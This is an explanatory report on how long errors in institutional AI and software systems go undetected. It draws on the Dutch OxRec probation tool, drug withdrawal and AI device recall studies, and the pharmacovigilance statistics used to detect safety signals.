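# How long AI errors persist in institutions before detection, and what shortens the lag

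## What detection lag is and how drug safety finds harms after approval

In 2018 the Dutch probation service began using OxRec, a statistical tool that estimates how likely a suspect or offender is to commit another crime. Two formulas in the software were swapped, so it scored prisoners as if they were free and vice versa. The justice inspectorate told the service's boards about the fault in July 2025 and published its findings in 2026 as *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms").

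Delays like this one have two parts. Detection lag runs from the first wrong decision a fault causes until someone able to act recognises the fault. Correction lag runs from then until the institution removes the fault or repairs the damage to the people affected. Both matter most for consequential decisions, which seriously affect a person's health, money, liberty, work or legal position. Institutions now use software to make or prepare many of these decisions. Drug regulators have faced a similar problem for much longer, because they approve drugs on limited evidence and some harms appear only in ordinary use. Since the 1960s, governments have therefore built up pharmacovigilance, the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines after they reach the market.

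### The points on the clock

Breaking the delay into steps helps, because an institution can be quick at one and very slow at the next. The OxRec dates below come from the inspectorate and from State Secretary Van Bruggen's written answers to parliament, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026).

| Point | What happens | OxRec |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The institution starts using the system | 2018 |
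| First wrong decision | The fault first distorts a result that someone relies on | 2018 |
| First chance to notice | Someone has the information that would expose the fault | 2019 at the latest, when the developers' published formulas allowed a comparison with the code |
| First complaint | Someone objects | 2020, about a different problem |
| Recognition | Someone able to act learns of the fault | July 2025 |
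| Correction | The institution removes the fault or stops using the system | 12 February 2026, when the service paused OxRec |
| Repair | The people affected get a review or a remedy | None |

The detection lag was therefore about seven years. Probation officers were badly placed to catch the error sooner. They often never learn whether the person they assessed reoffended, so a wrong score looked just like a right one. The software did not show them how much each answer counted, and they were told on an internal podcast that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin. Someone with both the code and the published formulas could have found the swap in an afternoon, but the inspectorate found that the service had no clear arrangements for validating or maintaining its algorithms.

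The 2020 complaint did not expose the errors either, because answering it gave nobody a reason to examine the code. Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, warned that the tool's use of neighbourhood and income could amount to ethnic profiling. The service's director, Jessica Westerik, later said that the service had taken the warning "very seriously" but had enough scientific evidence for both factors, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

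Correction took another seven months. Van Bruggen said the service waited because a pause would change the daily work of many officers, and it first needed new working arrangements to protect the quality of its advice. On 15 December 2025 the government's Algorithm Register entry, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, still listed the tool as in use. The pause came on the day the inspectorate published its report. According to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the service applies OxRec about 44,000 times a year. At that rate, seven months means roughly 25,000 more assessments, though the service had started work on the software in the meantime.

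Repair may never happen. Van Bruggen told parliament that nobody can now establish whether officers would have given different advice, let alone whether courts would have decided differently, because every recommendation also rested on a human judgement that no one can reconstruct. For the same reason, the lag can be measured from the first wrong score but not from the first wrong court decision, if there was one.

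Most published figures measure something other than detection lag as defined here. For drugs, the usual source is a review by Onakpoya and colleagues of 462 medicines that one or more countries withdrew for safety reasons. According to Rawson (2016), in *Drug safety*, the reviewers calculated three intervals: from launch to the first report of the relevant harm, from launch to withdrawal, and from first report to withdrawal. None of these is detection lag, because launch comes before the first injury, sometimes by years, and a first report may appear in a journal long before anyone with authority accepts it. The interval from first report to withdrawal therefore includes both the end of detection and all of correction.

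Studies of AI differ even more among themselves. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared AI incidents with company filings. They dated 1,036 of the 1,901 incidents by when the harm began. Records for the other 865 did not give that date, so they used the date under which a database listed the event. That was reasonable for their purpose, and they report that their results hold under either date, but using listing dates would badly distort an estimate of lag. The OECD's incident-monitor entry *Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm* (2026) is dated 12 February 2026, although its summary traces the errors to 2018. Taking the entry's date as the start of the harm would make detection appear immediate.

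Engineers tend to measure detection lag in hours. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) covers 36 public AI incidents and reports a median time to detection of 72 hours. Across classes of failure, the time ranged from 2 hours for infrastructure faults to 720 hours for faults in the evaluation of the system itself. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed a single personal-assistant system and found failures that went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu owned the system, read its output and fixed its faults with an AI coding assistant, so complaint and recognition were the same event. In a probation service or a hospital, they can be years apart. The difference between Wu's 60 days and OxRec's seven years is therefore not evidence that newer systems reveal their faults faster.

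### Which errors count

The inspectors found several different things wrong with OxRec, and only some of them were errors of AI in any strict sense.

The swapped formulas were a programming mistake that would have done the same damage in a spreadsheet. People wrote a fixed rule incorrectly, and the software applied it every time. The software also counted anyone detained for less than six months as free. The swap happened to cancel this second fault, so a spot check on short-term prisoners would not have exposed either one.

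An AI-induced error comes from what a model has learned or generated, so it can occur even when the code is correct. OxRec's weights came from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. The Dutch service applied them to suspects and to convicted people who had never been in prison, and it defined eleven of the thirteen variables differently. The tool ranked people less accurately after the move, possibly because of it. It scored 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Dutch validation study, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every reoffender ranks above everyone who did not reoffend. The service also ran the tool as though nobody had a severe mental illness, so people who did have one got scores that were too low.

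Human error is more familiar. An officer enters the wrong age or misreads a risk category, and the mistake usually affects one file at a time. The distinction is less clear when an officer accepts a bad score that she had the means to question, because both she and the tool have failed.

The dispute over neighbourhood and income is about policy. The software used those variables because the institution wanted it to. The inspectorate holds that the service lacked the safeguards needed to use them lawfully, while Van Bruggen holds that such distinctions can be justified under strict conditions. If a rule is lawful but harsh, the people it harms may have good reason to object, but there is no hidden malfunction to detect, and it is up to legislators to change the rule. If a court later finds the rule unlawful, the case looks much more like an error, and people can disagree about when it was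 recognised.

The line between AI and ordinary statistics is unsettled, and where it falls seems to depend partly on who is speaking. The inspectorate classed OxRec as an AI system under the EU's AI Act, but not three tools for assessing sex offenders, because people had devised their scoring rules. The probation service replied that OxRec does not keep learning in use. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, point out that the Act does not require this, but they have their own reservations about the classification. OxRec rests on Cox regression, a method from the 1970s in which people choose the variables and the structure and the algorithm only estimates the weights. However, the naive Bayes method in many spam filters does no more than that, and computer scientists call it machine learning.

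How long an error goes undetected probably depends less on whether the system is called AI than on the setting where it is used. Much of the institutional evidence concerns older rule-based automation, including Michigan's unemployment-fraud system and Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments. Those cases are good evidence of how agencies treat complaints about a computer, but weaker evidence of how a language model's mistakes are discovered.

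A more useful distinction is between a systematic fault, which repeats across many decisions, and an isolated wrong output, which the system may not produce again even for a similar case. With a systematic fault the damage grows with the lag:

wrong results before recognition ≈ decisions per year × share affected × detection lag in years

The inspectorate ran simulations of OxRec with and without its flaws and estimated that about 21% of general reoffending scores fell in the wrong risk category, 14.4% too low and 6.7% too high. At 44,000 uses a year over seven years, that is about 65,000 scores in the wrong category. This figure is rough because the simulations used possible combinations of answers, which are not equally common among real people, and because they included problems with the borrowed Swedish model as well as the coding faults.

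It is often impossible to tell from a single case which sort of error it is. Wu's assistant once sent its user a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A logging bug had fed an error page to the language model, and the bug could have produced more inventions like this one, even though it looked like a freak case. This is why *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) treats individual reports as the way to discover harm, but holds that they must be aggregated before anyone can act on it. Drug regulators reached a similar view sixty years ago.

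### From trial to warning label

Drug trials are poor at finding rare harms, mainly because they are small. Pre-approval studies generally enrol no more than 3,000 people (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*). If a drug injures one patient in 10,000, the chance that a trial of 3,000 contains no case is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74%. A trial would need around 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including even one case, and one case would hardly prove that the drug caused the injury.

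Besides being small, trials tend to leave out the very young, the very old, people with several illnesses and people on other medicines, all of whom will take the drug once it is on sale. Trials also end too early to catch slow harms. At launch, doctors may understand a drug's common side effects fairly well, but they know little about those that are rare or take years to develop. *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* makes this point about cancer drugs as well as others.

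Thalidomide brought this weakness to public attention. The drug went on sale in West Germany in the late 1950s as a sedative and a treatment for morning sickness, and spread to more than 50 countries. According to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, cases of phocomelia, a rare malformation of the limbs, had appeared in Germany by 1959, but doctors did not link them to the drug until 1961. By then the drug had harmed, or would go on to harm, an estimated 12,000 infants, about 40% of whom died. Two doctors made the connection separately. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* recounts that William McBride, in Australia, wrote to *The Lancet* that malformations, normally found in about 1.5% of babies, had risen to as much as 20% among babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. In Germany, a Dr Lenz raised the same suspicion at a paediatric meeting.

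Both warnings depended on an alert doctor who happened to see several cases. Governments responded by setting up systems through which every doctor could report a suspected harm. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in the mid-1960s, and in 1968 the World Health Organization started a programme through which ten countries pooled their national reports. It had 165 members by 2019, according to *WHODrug*. The United States did not introduce MedWatch, its single reporting system for clinicians and consumers, until 1993, according to *Adverse drug reaction reporting and monitoring*. Governments were slower to give regulators powers to act. Britain's Medicines Act of 1968 took effect in 1971 and covered only new drugs, and *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* describes how thousands of older products stayed in use without further review. The official reassessment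 of those products ran from 1975 to 1990.

Drug safety monitoring after approval usually begins when a patient falls ill after taking a drug and a doctor, the patient or the manufacturer files a spontaneous report, an unsolicited account of the suspected harm. The report records the drug, dose, dates and batch number, the patient's other medicines and what happened next. The reporter does not have to prove that the drug caused the harm. National centres collect the reports and pass them to the WHO's database, where analysts read them and run statistical screens for drugs and harms that are reported together unusually often. They are looking for a signal, which is information that suggests a new or stronger link between a drug and a harm and justifies an investigation.

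Assessors then ask whether the drug caused the symptoms. One test is to stop the drug and see whether the symptoms fade, and sometimes to give it again and see whether they return. Assessors grade the link on a scale from certain to unlikely, with separate categories for reports that lack enough information to judge. Balendran and colleagues stress that this work also protects useful drugs, since a report may name the wrong one of several medicines as the cause.

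If the link holds up, the regulator can change the label, issue a warning, restrict the drug or take it off the market. Regulators with much the same evidence sometimes choose differently. Europe withdrew the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, while Australia, Canada and the United States kept it on the market under strict limits. Rawson sees no reason to expect a slow response to follow a slow discovery. A serious reaction may go undetected for years and then end a drug's sale within days of being found, while one that appears soon after launch may not warrant withdrawal.

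Each step corresponds to a stage on the OxRec clock. A report corresponds to a complaint, a signal followed by assessment to recognition, and the regulator's decision to correction. Repair has no counterpart, because pharmacovigilance protects future patients and leaves compensation for patients already harmed to other bodies.

Peter Embí, a physician and specialist in medical informatics, called the same task for algorithms "algorithmovigilance". He led a panel with that title at a medical informatics forum in 2019 (Regenstrief Institute, *Algorithmovigilance*, 2019), although writers usually date the word to his 2021 commentary in *JAMA Network Open*. In Healthcare Innovation's *Does Healthcare Need an Algorithmovigilance Movement?*, he traced it to a remark he had made at a research meeting in Portland, Oregon. His early definition was the systematic monitoring of algorithms for expected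 or unexpected health effects. The published definition, which Embí (2024) repeated to a US government advisory committee, closely follows the wording of the one for pharmacovigilance and covers the evaluation, monitoring, understanding and prevention of algorithms' adverse effects. It applies only to health care, so it excludes tools like OxRec.

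## Time to withdrawal or recall in drugs and AI medical devices

Regulators record when they approve a drug or medical device and usually when it leaves the market, so researchers can follow hundreds of products instead of relying on single cases such as thalidomide or OxRec. The median times they report range from about 15 months for recalled AI devices to 18 years for withdrawn drugs. Much of this difference seems to come from which products the researchers counted and how long they could follow them, so AI faults may not be found as much sooner as these medians suggest.

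### Withdrawn drugs

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites and reference books for prescription medicines that a company or regulator had withdrawn because of a suspected adverse reaction. They calculated the three intervals described earlier using the year of the first report in the literature and the year of the first withdrawal in any country. Nearly all the withdrawals happened between 1953 and 2013.

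| Interval | All 462 drugs: median (middle half) | Launched after 1960: median (middle half) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years (2–20) | 4 years (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years (1–15) | 3 years (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years (6–34) | 10 years (3–19) |

The first two medians do not add up to the third, because medians of such lopsided data rarely do.

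Drugs with an early first report of a reaction were not withdrawn any sooner after that report than drugs with a late one. Onakpoya and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent enforcement and the difficulty of proving that a drug caused a reaction. For 71% of the withdrawals, the best evidence was case reports, which describe one or a few patients. Better reporting would have shortened the wait for the first report, but probably not the years of delay after it.

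*Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) examined 95 drugs for which death was a documented reason for withdrawal. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death and 12 in the second year. The other 38 (47%) took more than two years, and the interval had not shortened in 60 years. The longest interval for any of the 95 drugs was 56 years, for phenobarbital, which Sweden withdrew in 1985 after a first reported death in 1929.

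Not all of this delay was a failure. Withdrawal took an average of 13 years from the first reported death when the deaths came from overdoses, and 4 years when they occurred at normal doses. A sedative that is dangerous only in overdose may still be worth having, so a regulator may have known about the deaths for years and judged that the benefits outweighed them.

In both studies, the measured delay ends at the first withdrawal anywhere in the world, which understates the delay for many patients. Of the 462 drugs, 179 were withdrawn in only one country, and just 43 were withdrawn worldwide. The first recorded death linked to the painkiller metamizole was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974, Sweden brought it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, and other countries kept it on sale with a changed label.

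Both studies also start measuring late, because neither has the date of the first injury. Onakpoya and colleagues seem optimistic in thinking that the gap between injury and first report was too short to matter much. The first child harmed by thalidomide was born in Germany in December 1956, nearly five years before doctors linked such injuries to the drug. Onakpoya and colleagues' own 2015 paper also mentions dithiazanine iodide, a drug linked to eight deaths, of which only two were reported in journals and the other six were in a drug company's brochure.

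### Drugs followed from approval

In *How safe are new drugs?*, Lexchin (2014) examined all 528 new active substances that Canada approved from 1990 to 2009. By October 2013, 22 of them (4.2%) had been withdrawn, after a median of 1,271 days, or about three and a half years. Lexchin could calculate the share withdrawn because the study also counted drugs that stayed on sale, which a list of withdrawn drugs leaves out.

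That is much shorter than 10 or 18 years, but Canada was not necessarily quicker to withdraw drugs. Onakpoya and colleagues checked their 2016 data against a Canadian median of 3.5 years, which matches Lexchin's. When they kept only the 72 drugs from the same period, their median fell from 18 years to 3, because a 20-year window cannot include a 30-year delay.

This bias, called right truncation, also weakens some of the evidence for progress. Onakpoya and colleagues found that the more recently a drug was launched, the sooner someone reported a reaction. Better reporting probably explains part of this. However, a drug launched in 2005 could enter their data only if it was withdrawn for harm within about eight years, while a drug launched in 1955 had almost sixty.

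In Lexchin's data, regulators also varied widely in how quickly they acted once they knew of a problem. Half of the 22 drugs had received a serious safety warning before they left the market. The warning came a median of 907 days after approval, and withdrawal followed a median of 329 days later. Withdrawal came 23 days after the warning for the cholesterol drug cerivastatin and 3,117 days after it for the diet drug sibutramine.

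The approval date can also be a poor starting point. Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, never went on sale in Canada because of a price dispute, so it could not have harmed Canadian patients through normal sales. It still counts as a delay of 1,041 days. Three more of the 22 withdrawals may have had little to do with hidden harm. Two of the drugs had failed to show enough benefit, and the third was withdrawn because of concerns about how its trials were run.

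Reports of suspected reactions in Canada rose ninefold between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. The share of drugs eventually withdrawn stayed between 3.9% and 4.4% for each five-year group of approvals. Lexchin suggests that monitoring may have improved while review before approval became less strict, but says that only internal government documents could settle the matter.

Withdrawal is rare because regulators usually respond to a new risk with a warning. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 123 new safety events had affected 71 of the medicines (32%). These were 61 boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a US label, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals, so a study of withdrawals alone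 would have missed nearly all of them. The median time from approval to a medicine's first event was 4.2 years.

The measured time to a first safety action is shorter when milder actions are counted. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) includes ordinary additions to the warnings section of a label. By that definition, 36 of 52 cancer drugs had a safety action, and the median time to the first was 2.2 years. Definition explains only part of the difference from Downing and colleagues' figure, since the FDA grants accelerated approval on less complete evidence and more risks may remain to be discovered.

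In 2007 a US law gave the FDA stronger powers to monitor drugs after approval. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) compared 560 drugs approved before or after the law took effect, following them to the end of 2024. After adjustment for the type of drug and approval, the time to the first safety action was 60% shorter under the new law, but this could be chance, since the uncertainty range was 85% shorter to 7% longer. Among drugs that had an action within five years of approval, the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years to 1.8.

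The five-year limit makes that last comparison fairer because it gives problems with older and newer drugs the same amount of time to emerge. But the comparison covers only drugs on which the FDA acted, and the FDA acted on a smaller share of the newer ones (14.4% against 20.7%, a difference that could be due to chance). The law may have led to some earlier warnings, but the study cannot show that the law shortened the wait for drugs in general.

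### Recalled AI devices

The FDA keeps a public list of medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of which are for radiology. Nearly all reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but usually doesn't require a clinical trial.

If a cleared device is faulty, the manufacturer may recall it. A recall is often milder than a drug withdrawal. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* that the legal definition of a recall covers correcting a product as well as removing it. A hospital may therefore go on using a recalled device after the manufacturer has fixed it.

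Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied the 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%). The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, and the middle half of the recalls came between 263 and 1,092 days.

Ren and colleagues then searched two databases for device problems. MAUDE holds reports that manufacturers, health workers and others send to the FDA. CORE-DB holds manufacturers' notices of corrective action, collected from regulators' websites in 18 European countries.

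| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Both databases | 16 | 8 |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 |
| US reports only | 36 | 6 |
| Neither | 826 | 22 |

Companies had recalled 27% of the devices that appeared in at least one database and 2.7% of the rest. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither, so someone watching only these two databases would have had no warning of about half the recalls. The manufacturers may have found those faults through their own testing, customers may have complained directly to the company, or the search by product name may have missed badly labelled reports.

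Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found much larger numbers from the same FDA list in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. In November 2024 they matched 950 devices to the agency's recall database and found 60 recalled devices with 182 recall events. Of those events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance.

The totals of 43 and 182 differ mostly because the studies count different things. Ren and colleagues count each device once, while Lee and colleagues count every pairing of a recall number with a device. One recall that covers four devices therefore counts as four events, as do four recalls of one device. On average, each recalled device had three events.

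The gap between 43 and 60 devices is harder to explain. Lee and colleagues had 47 more devices on their list, but at a recall rate of about 5% those would add only two or three recalled devices. The rest of the gap may come from how the teams looked for recalls. Ren and colleagues took their recall data from a dataset that Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) built for *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* from the FDA's website and each device's summary documents. Chen and colleagues used another extract of FDA data and counted 162 recalls among 878 devices.

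Counting events also makes the 43% hard to interpret, because one product with ten early recalls counts as much as ten products with one each. The chart in Lee and colleagues' paper also has a category for recalls dated before clearance, presumably because some recalls also covered an earlier version of the product. Their survival estimates are more useful because they count only each device's first recall and account for how long the device had been on the market. By these estimates, 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. The first year accounts for about two-fifths of the five-year risk, so recalls do seem to cluster somewhat early.

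Lee and colleagues say that the share of recalls in the first year is about double that for all 510(k) devices, citing *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021). However, Dubin and colleagues followed every device for at least two years and some for twelve, which left more time for late recalls and so lowered the first-year share. They estimated that 12.6% of 510(k) devices are recalled within nine years. Radiology had the highest risk of any specialty, 57% above orthopaedics, so AI devices would probably have a fairly high recall rate even if the AI never failed.

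Lee and colleagues also provide rare data on correction lag. When they finished collecting data, 108 of the 182 recalls (59%) were still unresolved, and 20 of these had been open for more than three years. Some units in an open recall may already have been fixed, but the recall's start date is clearly too early to count as the end of correction.

### What the survival model can show

Ren and colleagues used a Weibull survival model to find out which devices companies recall sooner. The model estimates the hazard, which here is the rate at which companies recall devices they have not recalled before. Devices with no recall by the end of the study still contribute information, because they went at least that long without one.

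The Weibull model assumes that the hazard changes smoothly as devices age. The chance of a recall by age *t* is

1 − exp(−(*t*/λ)^α × *R*)

Here λ sets the time scale and *R* combines the effects of the device's features. The shape, α, determines whether recalls become rarer as devices age (α below 1), become more common (α above 1) or stay at a steady rate (α equal to 1). Each feature multiplies the hazard by a fixed amount, its hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means companies recall devices with that feature at twice the rate of otherwise similar devices without it.

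With only 43 recalls and more than 30 features to test, some features would look important by chance. Ren and colleagues therefore assumed at the start that most features matter little, and used a Bayesian method that moves a ratio far from 1 only when the evidence is strong. The method gives each ratio a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model and its starting assumptions are right. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

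| Feature | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval | Includes no effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software combined with a physical device | 4.45 | 1.92–10.66 | No |
| Appears in European notices only | 4.28 | 1.01–13.10 | No, but only just |
| Reported problem with how people used it | 3.33 | 0.97–10.71 | Yes |
| Report with insufficient information | 3.09 | 0.90–12.87 | Yes |
| Appears in both databases | 2.77 | 0.87–14.28 | Yes |
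| Not eligible for outside review | 1.67 | 0.86–5.05 | Yes |
| Radiology device | 1.52 | 0.84–5.20 | Yes |
| No information on whether a clinical study took place | 1.39 | 0.84–3.52 | Yes |

Three other features seemed to be associated with a lower hazard of recall, but their intervals also include 1. Ren and colleagues still treat all these features as associated with recall because they require only an 80% probability that the hazard ratio lies on one side of 1, which is a low threshold. Their main conclusion, that missing clinical information is associated with more recalls, is based on one of the weakest results in the table.

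Lee and colleagues found stronger evidence of a link between recall and clinical testing. The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Unlike Ren and colleagues, they did not adjust for whether a device included hardware, which may be one reason the results differ.

The result for European notices is partly circular. Manufacturers issue these notices when they correct a product, so a notice and a US recall may stem from the same decision. The model also treats a notice as a permanent feature of the device, whether the notice came before or after the recall. It cannot show that reading the notices would have revealed the fault sooner.

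The model also implies a nearly constant recall rate over the first year. For a typical radiology device with a clinical study and no reported problems, it estimates a 0.93% chance of recall within 90 days, 1.84% within 180 days and 3.69% within a year, so the risk roughly doubles when the time doubles. In Lee and colleagues' data, by contrast, the rate in the first year was about twice the rate in the next two years. Neither study has enough recalls to show which pattern is right.

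If the rate is close to constant, the median of 458 days is a poor measure of how quickly faults surface. At a low, steady rate, recalls are spread evenly over whatever period researchers observe. If they had watched every device for two and a half years, the median recall would come at about 15 months, even if many more recalls followed later. Windecker and colleagues report that approvals have grown exponentially in recent years, so many of the 903 devices had been approved only recently when the data ended.

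### Whether recalls reveal AI errors

Many of these recalls may have nothing to do with AI, since a scanner with an AI feature can be recalled for faulty wiring. In Ren and colleagues' data, 29 of the 43 recalled devices combined software with hardware. Companies had recalled 12.1% of all devices that combined the two, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. The recorded problems include mechanical and electrical faults and, in one case, contamination.

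Chen and colleagues sorted 162 recalls by cause. Software accounted for 75 (46%), nearly all classified as software design, and another 37 were still under investigation. These categories do not separate ordinary programming mistakes from bad outputs by a trained model. Lee and colleagues grouped 182 recall events by the type of problem the manufacturer described, and 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors. This grouping is closer to what matters for a patient, although a faulty sensor can also produce a wrong measurement.

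Launch is also a worse starting point for measuring detection lag in software than in drugs. A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, so it can cause harm from the first dose, even if the first injury comes later. A program may work well for years and then go wrong after an update. Windecker and colleagues point out that its accuracy may also fall when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients. Chen and colleagues attribute 11 recalls to changes in software, production, suppliers or labels. In such cases, the time since clearance may be much longer than the detection lag.

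Other faults never enter the data. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so if a company quietly repaired a model, the repair would not appear in their figures. Dubin and colleagues note that the contraceptive implant Essure left the market without a formal recall, despite major safety concerns. They also point out that problems are more likely to be found in devices that people use often.

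This may help explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. These companies may also sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault. If so, some devices have no recalls because few people use them.

A fairer comparison between drugs and AI devices would use the share of all approved products that had safety problems by the same age. Five years after approval, the FDA had taken safety action on 20.7% of the older drugs and 14.4% of the newer ones in Doernberg and colleagues' study, while Lee and colleagues estimate that 8.2% of AI devices had been recalled. These figures give no sign that AI faults are found sooner, although a drug warning is not equivalent to a device recall, and AI devices may do less harm.

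## Reports from users and clinicians, and the statistics that search them

A spontaneous report usually describes one person, and the reader can rarely be sure what caused the harm. Regulators also receive far too many reports to study each one closely. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues, 2015) used a copy of the FDA's drug database with 4.2 million reports from mid-2003 to early 2007. Only 220 of them linked the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin to rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue. Regulators look for such combinations with disproportionality analysis, which identifies products and harms that appear together in reports more often than expected from the rest of the database.

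An analyst can run this search without knowing how many people took the drug, a figure that report databases lack. An agency that collected complaints about AI systems would often lack the equivalent figure, the number of decisions each system makes, because usually only the organisation running the system knows it.

### Counting combinations of product and harm

Suppose a regulator collects complaints about software that decides benefit claims. Twelve of its 100 reports about System A allege a wrongful denial, as do 100 of its 4,000 reports about all other systems. The numbers are invented, but the analysis follows the steps drug regulators use, starting with a two-by-two table.

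| | Wrongful denial | Any other complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | *a* = 12 | *b* = 88 | 100 |
| All other systems | *c* = 100 | *d* = 3,900 | 4,000 |
| Total | 112 | 3,988 | 4,100 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of reports that allege wrongful denial in each row:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = 0.12 ÷ 0.025 = 4.8

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

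ROR = (*a*/*b*) ÷ (*c*/*d*) = (12 × 3,900) ÷ (88 × 100) ≈ 5.3

The two ratios are close when the harm makes up a small part of all reports. The 95% confidence interval for the ROR is exp(ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)), which here runs from 2.8 to 10.0. Most of that uncertainty comes from 1/*a*, so the interval can be wide even in a database with millions of reports if only a few of them concern the pair in question.

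The information component (IC) compares *a* with the number of reports the analyst would expect if system and complaint were unrelated. System A has 100 of the 4,100 reports, so it should have 100/4,100 of the 112 wrongful denials, or about 2.7:

IC = log₂[(12 + ½) ÷ (2.7 + ½)] ≈ 1.95

An IC of 0 means that the count matches expectation, and each extra point means a doubling.

The halves in that formula provide shrinkage, which matters when counts are small. Suppose System B, also in the table, has a single report, which alleges wrongful denial. The expected number is 0.027, so one report is about 37 times as many as expected, but it is too little evidence to justify an investigation. Adding a half to both numbers cuts the ratio from 37 to 2.8, while System A's falls only from 4.4 to 3.9. System B's IC is still 1.5, but its lower limit is about −2.3, so it doesn't count as a signal.

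| Measure | System A | Usual threshold for a signal |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | 4.8, with chi-squared of 33 | At least 2, with chi-squared of at least 4 and three or more reports |
| ROR | 5.3 (2.8 to 10.0) | Lower limit above 1, often with three or more reports |
| IC | 1.95 (lower limit about 1) | Lower limit above 0 |

Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from the counts expected if the pair were unrelated. An unrelated pair will have a value above 4 slightly less than one time in 20, so in a database with many thousands of pairs, some signals will be flukes.

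According to Hashiguchi and colleagues, at the time of their study the European Medicines Agency used the PRR, the Netherlands used the ROR and the World Health Organization used the IC. The FDA used a fourth method, the gamma Poisson shrinker, which draws on the whole database to estimate how strongly to pull small counts towards the average. Researchers now often require several methods to agree. *Adverse events related to neuromuscular blocking agents* uses two methods and drops any reaction with fewer than three reports, while *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists* counts a signal only if it passes all four.

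A small number of reports can decide whether a drug shows a signal. *Angiogenesis inhibitors and the risk of peripheral artery aneurysm and dissection* looks at cancer drugs that block the growth of blood vessels. In the FDA's data, 31 reports linked these drugs to a bulge or tear in a peripheral artery, and about 308,000 linked them to other problems. For all other drugs, the figures were 75 and 2.4 million. The ROR was 3.3 (2.2 to 5.0), which is a signal. For bulges alone, there were 12 reports and the ROR was 1.9, but its lower limit was 0.99, just below the 1 needed for a signal.

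None of these ratios is a ratio of risks. *Exploring Connections Between Weight‐Loss Medications and Thyroid Cancer* warns that the ROR measures neither absolute risk nor causation. In the invented example, System A's PRR depends partly on complaints that have nothing to do with denials. If the developer rewrote a confusing form and this cut the other complaints from 88 to 44, the PRR would rise from 4.8 to 8.6, even though the system would be denying as many people as before.

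### Faults that every system shares

Comparing a product with others also hides errors that are equally common in all of them. Suppose every other system wrongly denies claims as often as System A does, and people complain about it just as much. Wrongful denials then make up 480 of the 4,000 other reports, or 12%. The PRR is 0.12 ÷ 0.12 = 1, the ROR is also 1, and the IC is 0. These values would stay the same even if wrongful denials grew a hundredfold in every system.

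This is probably a bigger problem for AI than for drugs. Several agencies may buy benefit software from different suppliers who all built it on the same language model, and a complaints database would list the products as separate systems. If each report also named the underlying model, an analyst could group the products and compare them with software built on something else. If the database contains no such software, the comparison has to come from elsewhere, such as the error rate before the agencies introduced the software.

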